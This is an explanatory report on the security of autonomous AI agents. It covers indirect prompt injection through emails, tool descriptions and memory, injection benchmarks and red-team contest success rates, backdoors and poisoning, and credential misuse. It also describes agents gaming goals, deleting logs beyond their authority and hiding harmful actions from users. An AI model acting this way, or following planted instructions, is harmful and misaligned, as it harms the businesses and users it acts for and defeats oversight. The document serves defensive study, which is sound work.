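# Security risks of autonomous AI agents and their treatment in voluntary standards

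## What an AI agent is and how it gets authority to act

An AI agent is a system that combines at least one generative AI model with software that lets it use tools and take actions it chooses. The model is a program that produces text in response to text. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as sending an email, querying a database or making a payment. Organisations can give agents work that used to need a person at a computer, such as sorting support tickets, approving purchases and installing software updates. Agents also increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, according to joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency) and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

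This kind of work carries risks that conventional software mostly avoids. An agent reads material that strangers wrote, holds credentials for other systems and often acts without human approval. An attacker can try to steer it through the text it reads or steal its credentials. Even without an attacker, the agent can do damage through its own mistakes. Governments have published a good deal of advice on these risks. Much of it is voluntary, though some can acquire legal force indirectly, and some existing laws already cover what agents do.

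### NIST's definition and its limits

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards body, set out a working definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), which asked industry and researchers for advice on agent security. It defines an agent system as at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The scaffold is ordinary code that feeds text to the model, runs the tool calls the model requests and returns the results. The actions are discretionary because the model chooses which tool to use and when to use it. An agent that handles refunds can also choose the amount, whereas in a conventional refund program a programmer has written down every condition under which money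 leaves the account.

NIST then limited its questions to agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", such as making a payment, sending an email or deleting a file, but not just displaying text on a screen. It excluded chatbots and systems that look up documents before they answer, unless someone has set them up to act autonomously. It also excluded the use of agents as weapons in cyberattacks. Its questions therefore concern agents that people run for legitimate purposes and that go wrong.

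The distinction between a chatbot and an agent matters because a person has to act on a chatbot's error before it causes harm, whereas an agent can act on its own error. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a shop's employee that the shop owes a customer $400. The employee still has to believe the answer, open the payment system and send the money, and may notice the mistake at any of those steps. An agent with access to the payment account could make the same error and send the $400 itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners draw much the same distinction. They describe generative AI as making content for people to use or act on, and an agent as planning and acting without needing a person to step in. The distinction is less clear in actual products because a developer can attach tools to a chatbot. A chatbot with tools counts as an agent if any of those tools can change something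 outside the system.

### A refund agent at work

Consider a hypothetical online shop that runs an agent to deal with refund requests. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays refunds from the shop's payment account. The arrival of an email sets it going, so no employee has to press a button. Its access looks like this:

| System | What the agent reads | What it holds | What it can change |
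|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Customers' emails and attachments | A token to read and send mail | Messages that go out in the shop's name |
| Order database | Names, addresses, purchases, delivery notes | A database key | The status of an order |
| Payment account | Past payments and the result of each refund | A key that permits refunds | The shop's money |

Outsiders write more of this material than the table suggests. The emails can come from anyone who knows the address, and customers wrote the delivery notes stored in the shop's own database.

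A typical request passes through the system in the following steps.

1. The scaffold assembles a block of text from the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's email, and sends the whole block to the model.
2. The model produces text in reply. In this case the text is a request, in a fixed format, to look up the customer's order.
3. The scaffold recognises the request, attaches the database key and runs the query.
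4. The database returns the order record. The scaffold adds the record to the block as more text and sends everything to the model again.
5. The model requests a refund of $40. The scaffold calls the payment provider with the payment key, the money moves, and the provider's confirmation comes back as text.
6. The model requests an email to the customer and then produces a reply with no tool request in it, at which point the scaffold stops.

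Throughout this loop the model has no direct access to the payment account. It only produces text, some of which the scaffold turns into actions. The power to move money comes from the credential, which is a key, token or password that proves to another system that a request is allowed. The payment provider can check that the key is genuine and permits refunds, but it cannot tell from the key whether the customer's complaint was honest or whether anyone at the shop would have approved the payment.

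The shop's instructions, the customer's complaint and the database's answer all reach the model as text, and the loop by itself does not separate them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that external sources such as web search add material to the model's input, and that tools can send "potentially arbitrary instructions" back to it. Anyone who can get words into an email or a delivery note can therefore try to have the agent follow them, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Some agents also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier cases that the scaffold adds to the model's input, so an injected instruction can persist after the agent has finished with the email that contained it.

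The agent's authority comes from whoever set it up. Someone at the shop creates a payment key, chooses what it permits and stores it where the scaffold can use it. If the provider offers a key that can only refund existing orders, up to $100 each, the agent cannot use that key to exceed the limit, whatever text the model produces. If the shop instead installs the owner's all-purpose key and writes "never refund more than $100" in the standing instructions, the limit holds only as long as the model follows that instruction, though on an ordinary day nobody could tell this setup from the first.

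Larger systems divide this authority among several agents. According to the joint guidance, some agents can create sub-agents for subtasks, and one of its scenarios has separate agents for support tickets and for billing and refunds. If the shop split its work like that, the refund agent would get its requests from another agent and might never see the customer's email, but the text it read could still originally have come from a stranger.

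### Kinds of damage and where they begin

Security specialists describe damage to information systems in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that information reaches only people with a right to it, integrity means that data and systems change only in authorised ways, and availability means that they work when somebody needs them. The refund agent would breach confidentiality by emailing one customer's address to another, integrity by marking a parcel as returned when it was not, and availability by sending the order database so many queries that staff could no longer use it.

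US law defines a cybersecurity incident using the same three properties and adds violations of law and of security policy. A wrongful refund doesn't fit the three properties well, because every record may be accurate and every server running even though the shop has lost its money. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), addresses this gap in a footnote. It distinguishes a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, from a "control incident", in which the AI system is the source. The two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers, but a control incident can also fall outside cyber security, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

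NIST's January request sorted risks by where they begin. It set aside the flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak login checks, and concentrated on risks that come from having a model inside the system. NIST named three sources:

- adversarial data, which an attacker gets in front of the model during training or in use;
- backdoors that someone has deliberately placed in the model;
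- uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability.

A customer's email with hidden instructions belongs under adversarial data. The last source involves no attack. NIST's example is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates to avoid restarts. A refund agent told to keep complaints down might give refunds to every customer who sounds angry. Misunderstanding a vague instruction can have the same result, and the joint guidance treats it as a common risk.

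Data poisoning and backdoors usually enter a model before the shop receives it. In data poisoning, someone adds corrupt material to a model's training data so that the model makes worse decisions or favours outcomes the attacker chose. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that typically stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input, and poisoning is one way to plant it. A shop that rents its model from a supplier has little chance of finding either, because the model works normally in tests without the trigger.

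For an investigator, the most useful distinction is between actions that an attacker caused and actions that nobody ordered. NIST, NSA and CISA call an action "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. An action that follows from a prompt injection or a planted backdoor counts as instructed, because the attacker directed it. To tell the two kinds apart, the shop would need its own record of what the model had read and produced, because the payment provider's records would show a valid key and a well-formed request in every case.

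### Guidelines, standards and laws

Documents on agent security differ in what happens to a company that ignores them. A guideline is published advice that a company is free to ignore. A technical standard is a specification, adopted by a recognised body, that is precise enough to check a product or process against. A certification is an assessor's formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard or other requirements. A contract term is a promise that one party can enforce against the other, in court if necessary. A law is a rule that the state imposes on everyone within its scope and that courts or regulators enforce.

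NIST's work on agents has so far been at the advisory end of that range. The January announcement, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, says the replies will inform "voluntary guidelines and best practices". The October document on incidents consists of ten practices that it describes as voluntary.

### From "AI" to "SI" in US documents

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents across the executive branch (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). It does not change the wording of statutes. Older rules, contracts and grants are also exempt (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US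 agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), and the president's science adviser received 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

The order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, so both names refer to the same technology. The term can be misread because the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their October practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but their definition of an "SI agent" uses almost the same wording as NIST's in January and would also cover the shop's refund agent.

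The NIST centre that issued the January request has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST's list of the centre's publications. By October 2026 it was NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its tasks include writing security guidelines, helping industry develop voluntary standards and checking foreign models for backdoors. Other parts of the government have adopted the new term "SI" unevenly. Giella found both "SI" and "AI" on the websites of the State and Energy Departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "AI". A search for American guidance on agents therefore needs both the old and new names.

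## Prompt injection and how often it works

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into the text that a generative model receives, and the model follows them against the wishes of whoever runs it. Published success rates range from under 1% to over 80%. Much of that range comes from differences in which model the testers attacked, how hard they tried and what they counted as an attempt.

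### One stream of text

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its reply by predicting one token after another. It processes the shop's rule about refunds and the customer's complaint in the same way. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that "there is only ever 'next token'" inside the model.

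Scaffolds can label the parts of the input, for example by marking the shop's instructions as coming from the operator and the email as outside material. Developers train models to give the operator's words more weight. However, the markers are themselves tokens, and the training only makes the right behaviour more likely. Unlike a payment provider's computer, which refuses every forged key, a model trained to disregard orders inside emails disregards only most of them, and an attacker can keep rewording an email until a version works.

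A shop whose agent handles customer email cannot solve prompt injection by telling the model to ignore every request in an email, because handling requests is the agent's job. For example, "Please cancel my order and refund the delivery charge" is a legitimate instruction from a stranger. The agent has to work out which requests the sender is entitled to make, and much of its evidence is text the sender wrote.

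### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the system. An indirect injection comes from an attacker who has no access to the system and leaves the instructions in something it will read later. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV to instruct a recruiter's CV-scoring program to approve it.

If the shop let customers chat with the refund agent, a message that would be an indirect injection in an email would be a direct injection in the chat. Indirect injection is usually more serious for an agent because the attacker's words arrive while the agent is working with someone else's authority, and the person who asked for the work may never see them.

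The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits the formal distinction between direct and indirect injection to Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023). Greshake's group studied what were then new applications, such as chatbots with web search, in which a model read pages its user had never seen.

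### Routes into an agent

A survey by Dehghantanha (2026) groups attacks on agents by where they enter: the prompt, the store of documents that an agent consults, its tools and plug-ins, and the other agents it works with. The refund agent already reads text written by strangers in its mailbox and in the delivery notes in the order database. Web pages would be another route if the agent checked them, for example to see whether a courier had delivered a parcel. An attacker doesn't need to own the page. Dziemian and colleagues planted their test instructions in places such as reviews, code comments, sidebars and advertisements, where an outsider could plausibly add text to someone else's site.

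Tool descriptions are a less obvious route. The model reads the description of each tool, and for a plug-in, another company writes that description. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated the danger with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking agents to outside services. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), a tool that looked harmless changed its description after installation. The new description caused the agent to send the user's message history to a stranger through a separate, legitimate messaging tool. The user had already approved the messaging tool, so an approval prompt offered little protection. In the shop's case, a plug-in for comparing courier prices could affect how the agent uses the payment account, even if the plug-in has no access to money.

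An injection that reaches the agent's memory is hard to trace. Suppose an email leads the agent to write a false note about the shop's refund policy. In later cases the note looks like the agent's own experience, and nobody has reason to connect it with the email. Deleting the email would not help, because the shop would still have to find and remove the note. SmarterArticles describes a similar development in real attacks, in which outsiders plant configuration files that agents load and trust each time they start.

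### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack that has been around for nearly 30 years. Most business databases take commands in a language called SQL. A badly written order-lookup page pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, so a visitor can type a fragment of SQL that changes the command and read or alter the whole database. David C writes that many people with experience in web security assume prompt injection is the same kind of problem, and considers that assumption dangerous.

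Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database treats that text only as data, whatever characters it contains, so the visitor cannot use it to issue a command. David C dates the peak of SQL injection to around 2010, after which better defaults made it rare on websites.

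A language model has no separate step that settles what the command is before the outside text arrives, because both shape its prediction of each next token. Developers can train the model to favour the operator's instructions or mark the outside text more clearly, but David C treats such measures as attempts to add a distinction between commands and outside text to a technology that lacks one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be, and that a task may not suit a language model if the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

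The shop could have both problems in a single tool. If its order lookup uses parameterised queries, no email can make the database run a different command, but the agent is still exposed. The lookup can return a delivery note written by a stranger, and once the scaffold adds that note to the model's input, it may work as an instruction.

David C's argument is about guarantees inside the model. Injection success rates could still fall as developers improve their training, and other parts of the system can still enforce firm limits. For example, a payment key that cannot refund more than $100 keeps that limit during an injection. The NCSC post recommends safeguards of this kind because it views the model as a "confused deputy", a program with real authority that outsiders can trick into using that authority for them.

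### Known cases and NIST's classification

The best-known case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An outsider's email could lead Copilot to leak material from the recipient's files without the recipient clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, and Microsoft rated it critical and described it as command injection in a June 2025 advisory (CVE-2025-32711). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no affected customers.

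There is less evidence of attacks by criminals. SmarterArticles reports that the security company Check Point Research recorded a roughly fivefold rise in indirect injections between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. These detections show only attempts, and the count can rise because detectors improve. OWASP, a non-profit group that ranks software risks, still puts prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications, although *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that few incidents have come to light. One possible reason is that successful injections are hard to notice, since the agent's account of its actions may leave out the planted instruction.

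NIST is trying to standardise the terms for attacks on machine learning. Its draft Special Publication 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. NIST announced the draft on 9 November 2026. It focuses on agents and includes a new index of attacks on them. According to Cisco's summary, the previous taxonomy in the series listed direct and indirect prompt injection as separate techniques.

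These dimensions separate attacks that a victim might confuse. A planted email and a poisoned training set can both lead to a wrongful refund, but the email targets a system already in use and requires control of only one message, while poisoning requires access to training data. The attacker's goal is another dimension, since an attacker could use the same email to take the shop's money or to get another customer's address. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026.

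### How a test works

A test of indirect injection needs a legitimate task, a planted instruction and a criterion for success. For the refund agent, the task might be to answer ten customers' emails. The testers hide an instruction in one email, such as to refund somebody else's order, then check whether that refund went through. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result.

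*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most widely used tests built this way. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gave 629 cases. After each run, an ordinary program checks the simulated emails and accounts to judge the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use another language model for this because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

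A separate check establishes whether the agent completed the user's task, because an agent that does nothing would resist every attack. Even without an attack, the models of 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the tasks. The attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and rarely when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing out a security code. More capable models were often easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this is because weaker models sometimes followed the injected instructions but failed to complete the attacker's task.

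Testers can partly distinguish an agent that resists an attack from one that is unable to carry it out by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent cannot complete the task even then, its failure to do so under attack is weak evidence that it is secure. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo includes this check and has grown to more than 900 combinations of user tasks and attacker goals.

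### From 11% to 81% on the same model

The early AgentDojo rates came from a generic attack that was not tailored to any one model. The US AI Safety Institute's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) examined what a more determined attacker could do. The institute, later renamed CAISI, targeted an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo at the time.

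Staff from the institute and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of the office tasks, then tested them on office tasks they had held back, so that the result would not depend on attacks fitted to particular cases. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, which they were not designed for.

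The model was the same throughout, so the 11% mostly reflected the age of the attacks. Developers can train on published attacks, and a low score on an old set may mean only that the model has learned to recognise those attacks. The model dates from 2024, so these figures are out of date, but the problem applies to every fixed test, including those that developers use now.

The institute also broke its results down by the attacker's goal. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to copying a user's files and demanding a ransom. Attackers often succeeded in running a malicious program, but less often in stealing large amounts of data. A shop that saw only the average would not know whether its agent was likely to send a harmless email or hand over the customer database.

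### Two public competitions

Competitions partly avoid the problem of relying on old attacks, because participants invent new ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model exhibited each kind of forbidden behaviour in the contest at least once.

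Participants could attack in the chat itself or through material that the agent read. The second route worked much better:

| What the attacker achieved | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The gap between the two routes is widest for prohibited actions, the category that matters most for an agent with a payment key. Participants chose their own routes and may have saved their best ideas for the one that was working, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The percentages are also shares of sessions with a model, not of individual attempts. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, compared with the 12.7% that Zou and colleagues report for both routes together.

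A later Gray Swan contest, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed, dealt only with indirect injection. It had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Ordinary tools featured in 18 of the scenarios, programming in 15, and operating a computer through its screen in 8. Attackers had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also keep its final message from revealing that action. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because most people read the final message and skip the long log of tool calls. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, without telling the user it did either.

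Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's capability only weakly predicted its resistance. The overall success rate depends on which attacks are counted. The 8,648 successes were about 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts, but participants could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which about 12.8% succeeded.

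The two contests counted differently, used different models and scenarios, and set different conditions for success, so the difference between these rates and the 2025 rate of 27.1% does not show that agents became several times safer.

It is also unclear how the rates relate to ordinary use. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to produce. A criminal writing to the refund agent would know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn. But the average includes beginners' failures, and a few skilled participants had an outsized effect on the results. The rate for an expert with time to spare could be well above 8.5%.

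Some families of attack in the contest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks which beat the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones, but not the other way round. An attacker who has broken a more resistant model can therefore break many less resistant ones with little extra work.

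CAISI had already found large differences between developers in September 2025, when it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones. In its tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions, which included sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login credentials. Those models are now more than a year old, so the comparison is a poor guide to either side's current models. But it does show that two agents with the same tools and instructions can carry very different risks if they run on different models.

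### Rates for the models of 2026

Developers publish their own prompt injection results in system cards, which report a model's abilities and safety tests. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic states that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card, gives an attack success rate of 0.41% in programming tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks adapted to the model's behaviour, and the testers allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

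Anthropic tested prompt injection again for Mythos 5.1 in September. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved further. It also reports that the model tends to accept claims of authorisation it cannot verify, which it considers a relative weakness. This would be a problem for the refund agent, since a stranger can easily claim by email that the manager has approved a payment.

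Good results for the strongest models do not extend to every model that a company might use. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), published in November, tested injections in documents from which a model had to produce compliance paperwork. The average success rates were:

| Model | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% |
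| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% |

The bottom three are small models that anyone can download and run cheaply, which makes them attractive for routine office work. They are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the table compares generations as well as sizes. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 10.7% of the time on average, but four types succeeded only 0% to 5% of the time, so some other type must have succeeded considerably more often. Attackers can switch to whichever type works best.

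The 10.7% for Sonnet 5 and the 0.41% for Mythos 5 come from different tasks and different attacks, so they don't show which model is more resistant. Gray Swan's contests are better for comparing models because many models face the same scenarios. Gray Swan has repeated its indirect-injection contest through 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Gray Swan's newest contest, a three-week bounty, targets agents with the scaffolds that companies use in production. Testing a model in a simplified scaffold can miss both the protections and the weaknesses of the finished product.

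### What repetition does to a low rate

Even a 1% success rate is a risk, because email costs nothing to send and an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 attempts at 1%, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The same formula gives the following chances for the lowest and highest rates in the indirect-injection contest, with 1% for comparison:

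| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At a 1% success rate, the attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 69 emails, and at 0.5%, after about 139, so halving the rate only doubles the number of emails needed. To keep the chance of any success over 100 emails down to 1%, the shop would need a rate of about 0.01%, or one in 10,000, which is far below any of the rates above.

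These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is often wrong. If an attack always works on one agent in a hundred and never on the other 99, its average success rate is 1%, but sending it a hundred times to the same agent achieves no more than sending it once. Real attacks fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. When CAISI tried each of its five attacker goals 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, it would have risen to almost 100%. Repetition helped the attacker in some cases because the model's replies vary by chance, but in others the attack kept failing.

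When attackers change the attack between attempts, the success rate comes closer to what the formula predicts. Zou and colleagues collected 4,700 successful attacks from their contest, an average of over a hundred per scenario, and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt produced a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models. By the formula, ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would succeed at least once 89% of the time. Attackers who learn from their failures can exceed the formula's prediction because their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first, which is how the testers of January 2025 raised their success rate from 11% to 81%.

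Repeated attempts also give the defender a chance to detect the attack. A hundred strange emails to the refund agent leave a hundred entries in its log, and David C points out that failed tool calls can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. If the shop notices after the twentieth email and blocks the sender, the other 80 never reach the agent. The attacker's chance of success therefore also depends on how quickly someone checks the log.

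An attacker can avoid that by sending one email to each of a hundred shops. No single shop sees anything unusual, and the total number of attempts is the same. If all the shops run the same model in similar scaffolds, an email will tend to get the same result at most of them, so one that succeeds may succeed at dozens of shops on the same day.

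## Credentials and permissions that can be misused

An injected instruction can do only as much damage as the agent's credentials allow. Attackers can also bypass the model by stealing those credentials. For example, someone who steals the refund agent's payment key can use it without sending the agent an email.

### How an agent comes to act for someone

A service that receives a request has to settle two things. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request, and authorisation establishes what they may do. A password settles both at once, but it gives whoever has it the whole account. OAuth, a standard that most large online services support, lets a person give a program part of that access without revealing the password. If the shop's manager used it to connect the refund agent to the shop's mailbox, the steps would be roughly these:

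1. The agent's software sends the manager to the mail provider's own sign-in page, along with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The manager signs in there and approves the list.
3. The provider issues an access token, a string of characters that stands for the approval. The token carries scopes, which are labels for kinds of action, such as reading mail or sending it.
4. The scaffold attaches the token to each request. The provider checks that the token is genuine and still valid, and that its scopes cover the request.
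5. When the access token expires, the scaffold can use a second, longer-lived credential, called a refresh token, to get a new one without asking the manager again.

After the second step, the provider judges every request by the token alone, so, as with the payment key, it cannot tell who or what prompted the request. Scopes limit the kind of action but not the reason for it. For example, an agent with permission to send mail can reply to a customer or send the customer list to a stranger.

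Many services offer a simpler alternative, the API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that such keys typically give access to everything a service offers and do not prove who is using them.

### Borrowed logins and shared accounts

Giving the agent an employee's own login is even quicker. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains identity standards, considers this practice the most pressing security threat to agents. Its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) describes private equity firms whose AI assistants sign in as partners to examine planned acquisitions, and insurers whose agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. The foundation's members reported these cases without giving a count, so the reports do not show how widespread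 the practice is, though NIST also describes it as common.

Suppose an employee, Maria, gives the refund agent her login, and the payment log later shows that Maria refunded $90. She may have made the refund herself or told the agent to make it. The agent may also have decided on its own, or followed an instruction hidden in a customer's email. The log entry is the same in all four cases. If Maria denies making the refund, the shop cannot prove otherwise, and she cannot prove that the agent did it. The log lacks what security specialists call non-repudiation, which is evidence strong enough that whoever took an action cannot credibly deny it.

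Borrowing a login also makes the agent harder to stop, because the shop would have to lock Maria out as well. It weakens tools that detect stolen accounts, since they rely on each login having one user with fairly regular habits. An agent can end up with someone's login even if nobody deliberately hands it over. When it runs under an employee's user account, it can often use the files and open browser sessions on that person's computer.

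If an agent uses a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, Maria is not blamed for its actions, but the record can be just as unclear. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a team that puts a purchasing agent on an existing service account with broad rights. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that break company policy and changes to suppliers' bank details. The evidence consists of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, none of which explains on its own what happened.

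The payment log would differ with the login that the shop chose for its agent:

| Login the agent uses | Who appears in the log | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's own | Maria | Whether Maria or the agent acted |
| A shared service account | The account | Which program acted, and for whom |
| The agent's own | The refund agent | For whom the agent acted |
| The agent's own, linked to Maria | The refund agent, on behalf of Maria | What led the agent to act |

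The OpenID Foundation recommends the last arrangement and calls it the most important step in its filing.

### Five ways permissions go wrong

Companies often give an agent more access than its work requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guidance of May 2026, gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Haste is part of the reason. Identity teams told the OpenID Foundation that they get days, not months, to connect an agent. The right level of access is also hard to work out because an agent chooses its own steps. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how anyone can set the minimum access for a system whose actions are not fully predictable.

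An agent with more access than it needs can do serious harm in response to a small request. In one scenario from the joint guidance, a company lets an agent write to any part of its computers' file systems so that it can install security updates. An insider asks it to apply an update and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, even though the insider is not in the IT group allowed to delete them. NIST adds that an agent with tight permissions may still come across a forgotten credential and use it to gain further access. The company therefore has to consider the credentials the agent could find as well as those it was meant to have.

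Some systems check an agent's permissions only when it starts, then reuse the result. If the shop's manager withdrew permission to issue refunds at noon, an agent that had started at nine could keep issuing them until someone restarted it. The joint guidance describes a support agent whose outside scheduling component received broad access at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can use account functions that should require a new check each time, and can then reach the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

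NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. The longer a stolen token stays valid, the longer a thief can use it. Members of the OpenID Foundation have found working systems that store four-month tokens for agents, although the foundation recommends that most agent tokens expire within minutes. Short lifetimes give much less protection if a thief steals a refresh token, because the thief can keep requesting new access tokens. If several agents share a token, the company cannot cancel it for one agent without stopping the others, and the log does not show which agent acted.

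A thief who has an agent's key can impersonate the agent. The thief's requests never pass through the model, so training or instructing the model to refuse them doesn't help. Monitoring software that looks for unusual behaviour may also miss these requests if they resemble the agent's normal ones. Attackers can also impersonate a legitimate tool by publishing their own under a similar name. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent's tools ask the user for more information in the middle of a task, and NIST warns that they could ask for a password. The protocol's rules advise against using this feature for sensitive information.

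When one agent trusts another, the trusted agent can gain powers that nobody decided to give it. Suppose the shop's support agent tells the refund agent that a customer's claim is valid, and the refund agent accepts this without checking. Whoever controls the support agent can then obtain refunds, even though that agent has no payment key and no list of its permissions would show this power.

### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

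The joint guidance combines several of these failures in a procurement scenario. An organisation has an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and it reviews those permissions only when the agent goes into service. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes control of a tool in the procurement agent's workflow that the organisation considers low-risk. By sending carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

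The agent here is a confused deputy. It acts for an attacker who has no right to approve payments, using its own right to do so. The finance system cannot detect this by checking permissions, because it checks the agent's permissions, which are valid.

The audit logs look legitimate for the same reason. An entry might accurately show that the procurement agent approved an invoice at 10:14, using a valid credential and staying within its permissions. The attack produces no failed logins, unknown users or refused requests for an auditor to find. A finance log does not normally record why the agent approved an invoice, so to find the fraud, the auditor would have to compare the payment with other evidence, such as what the supplier delivered or what the compromised tool had sent the agent.

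A confused deputy also needs a different remedy from a stolen token. After a theft, the organisation can cancel the token and issue another. That would not help with the procurement agent, which would use the new token for the attacker just as it used the old one. The organisation has to find the compromised tool or reduce what the agent can do at the tool's request.

### Two breaches through AI integrations

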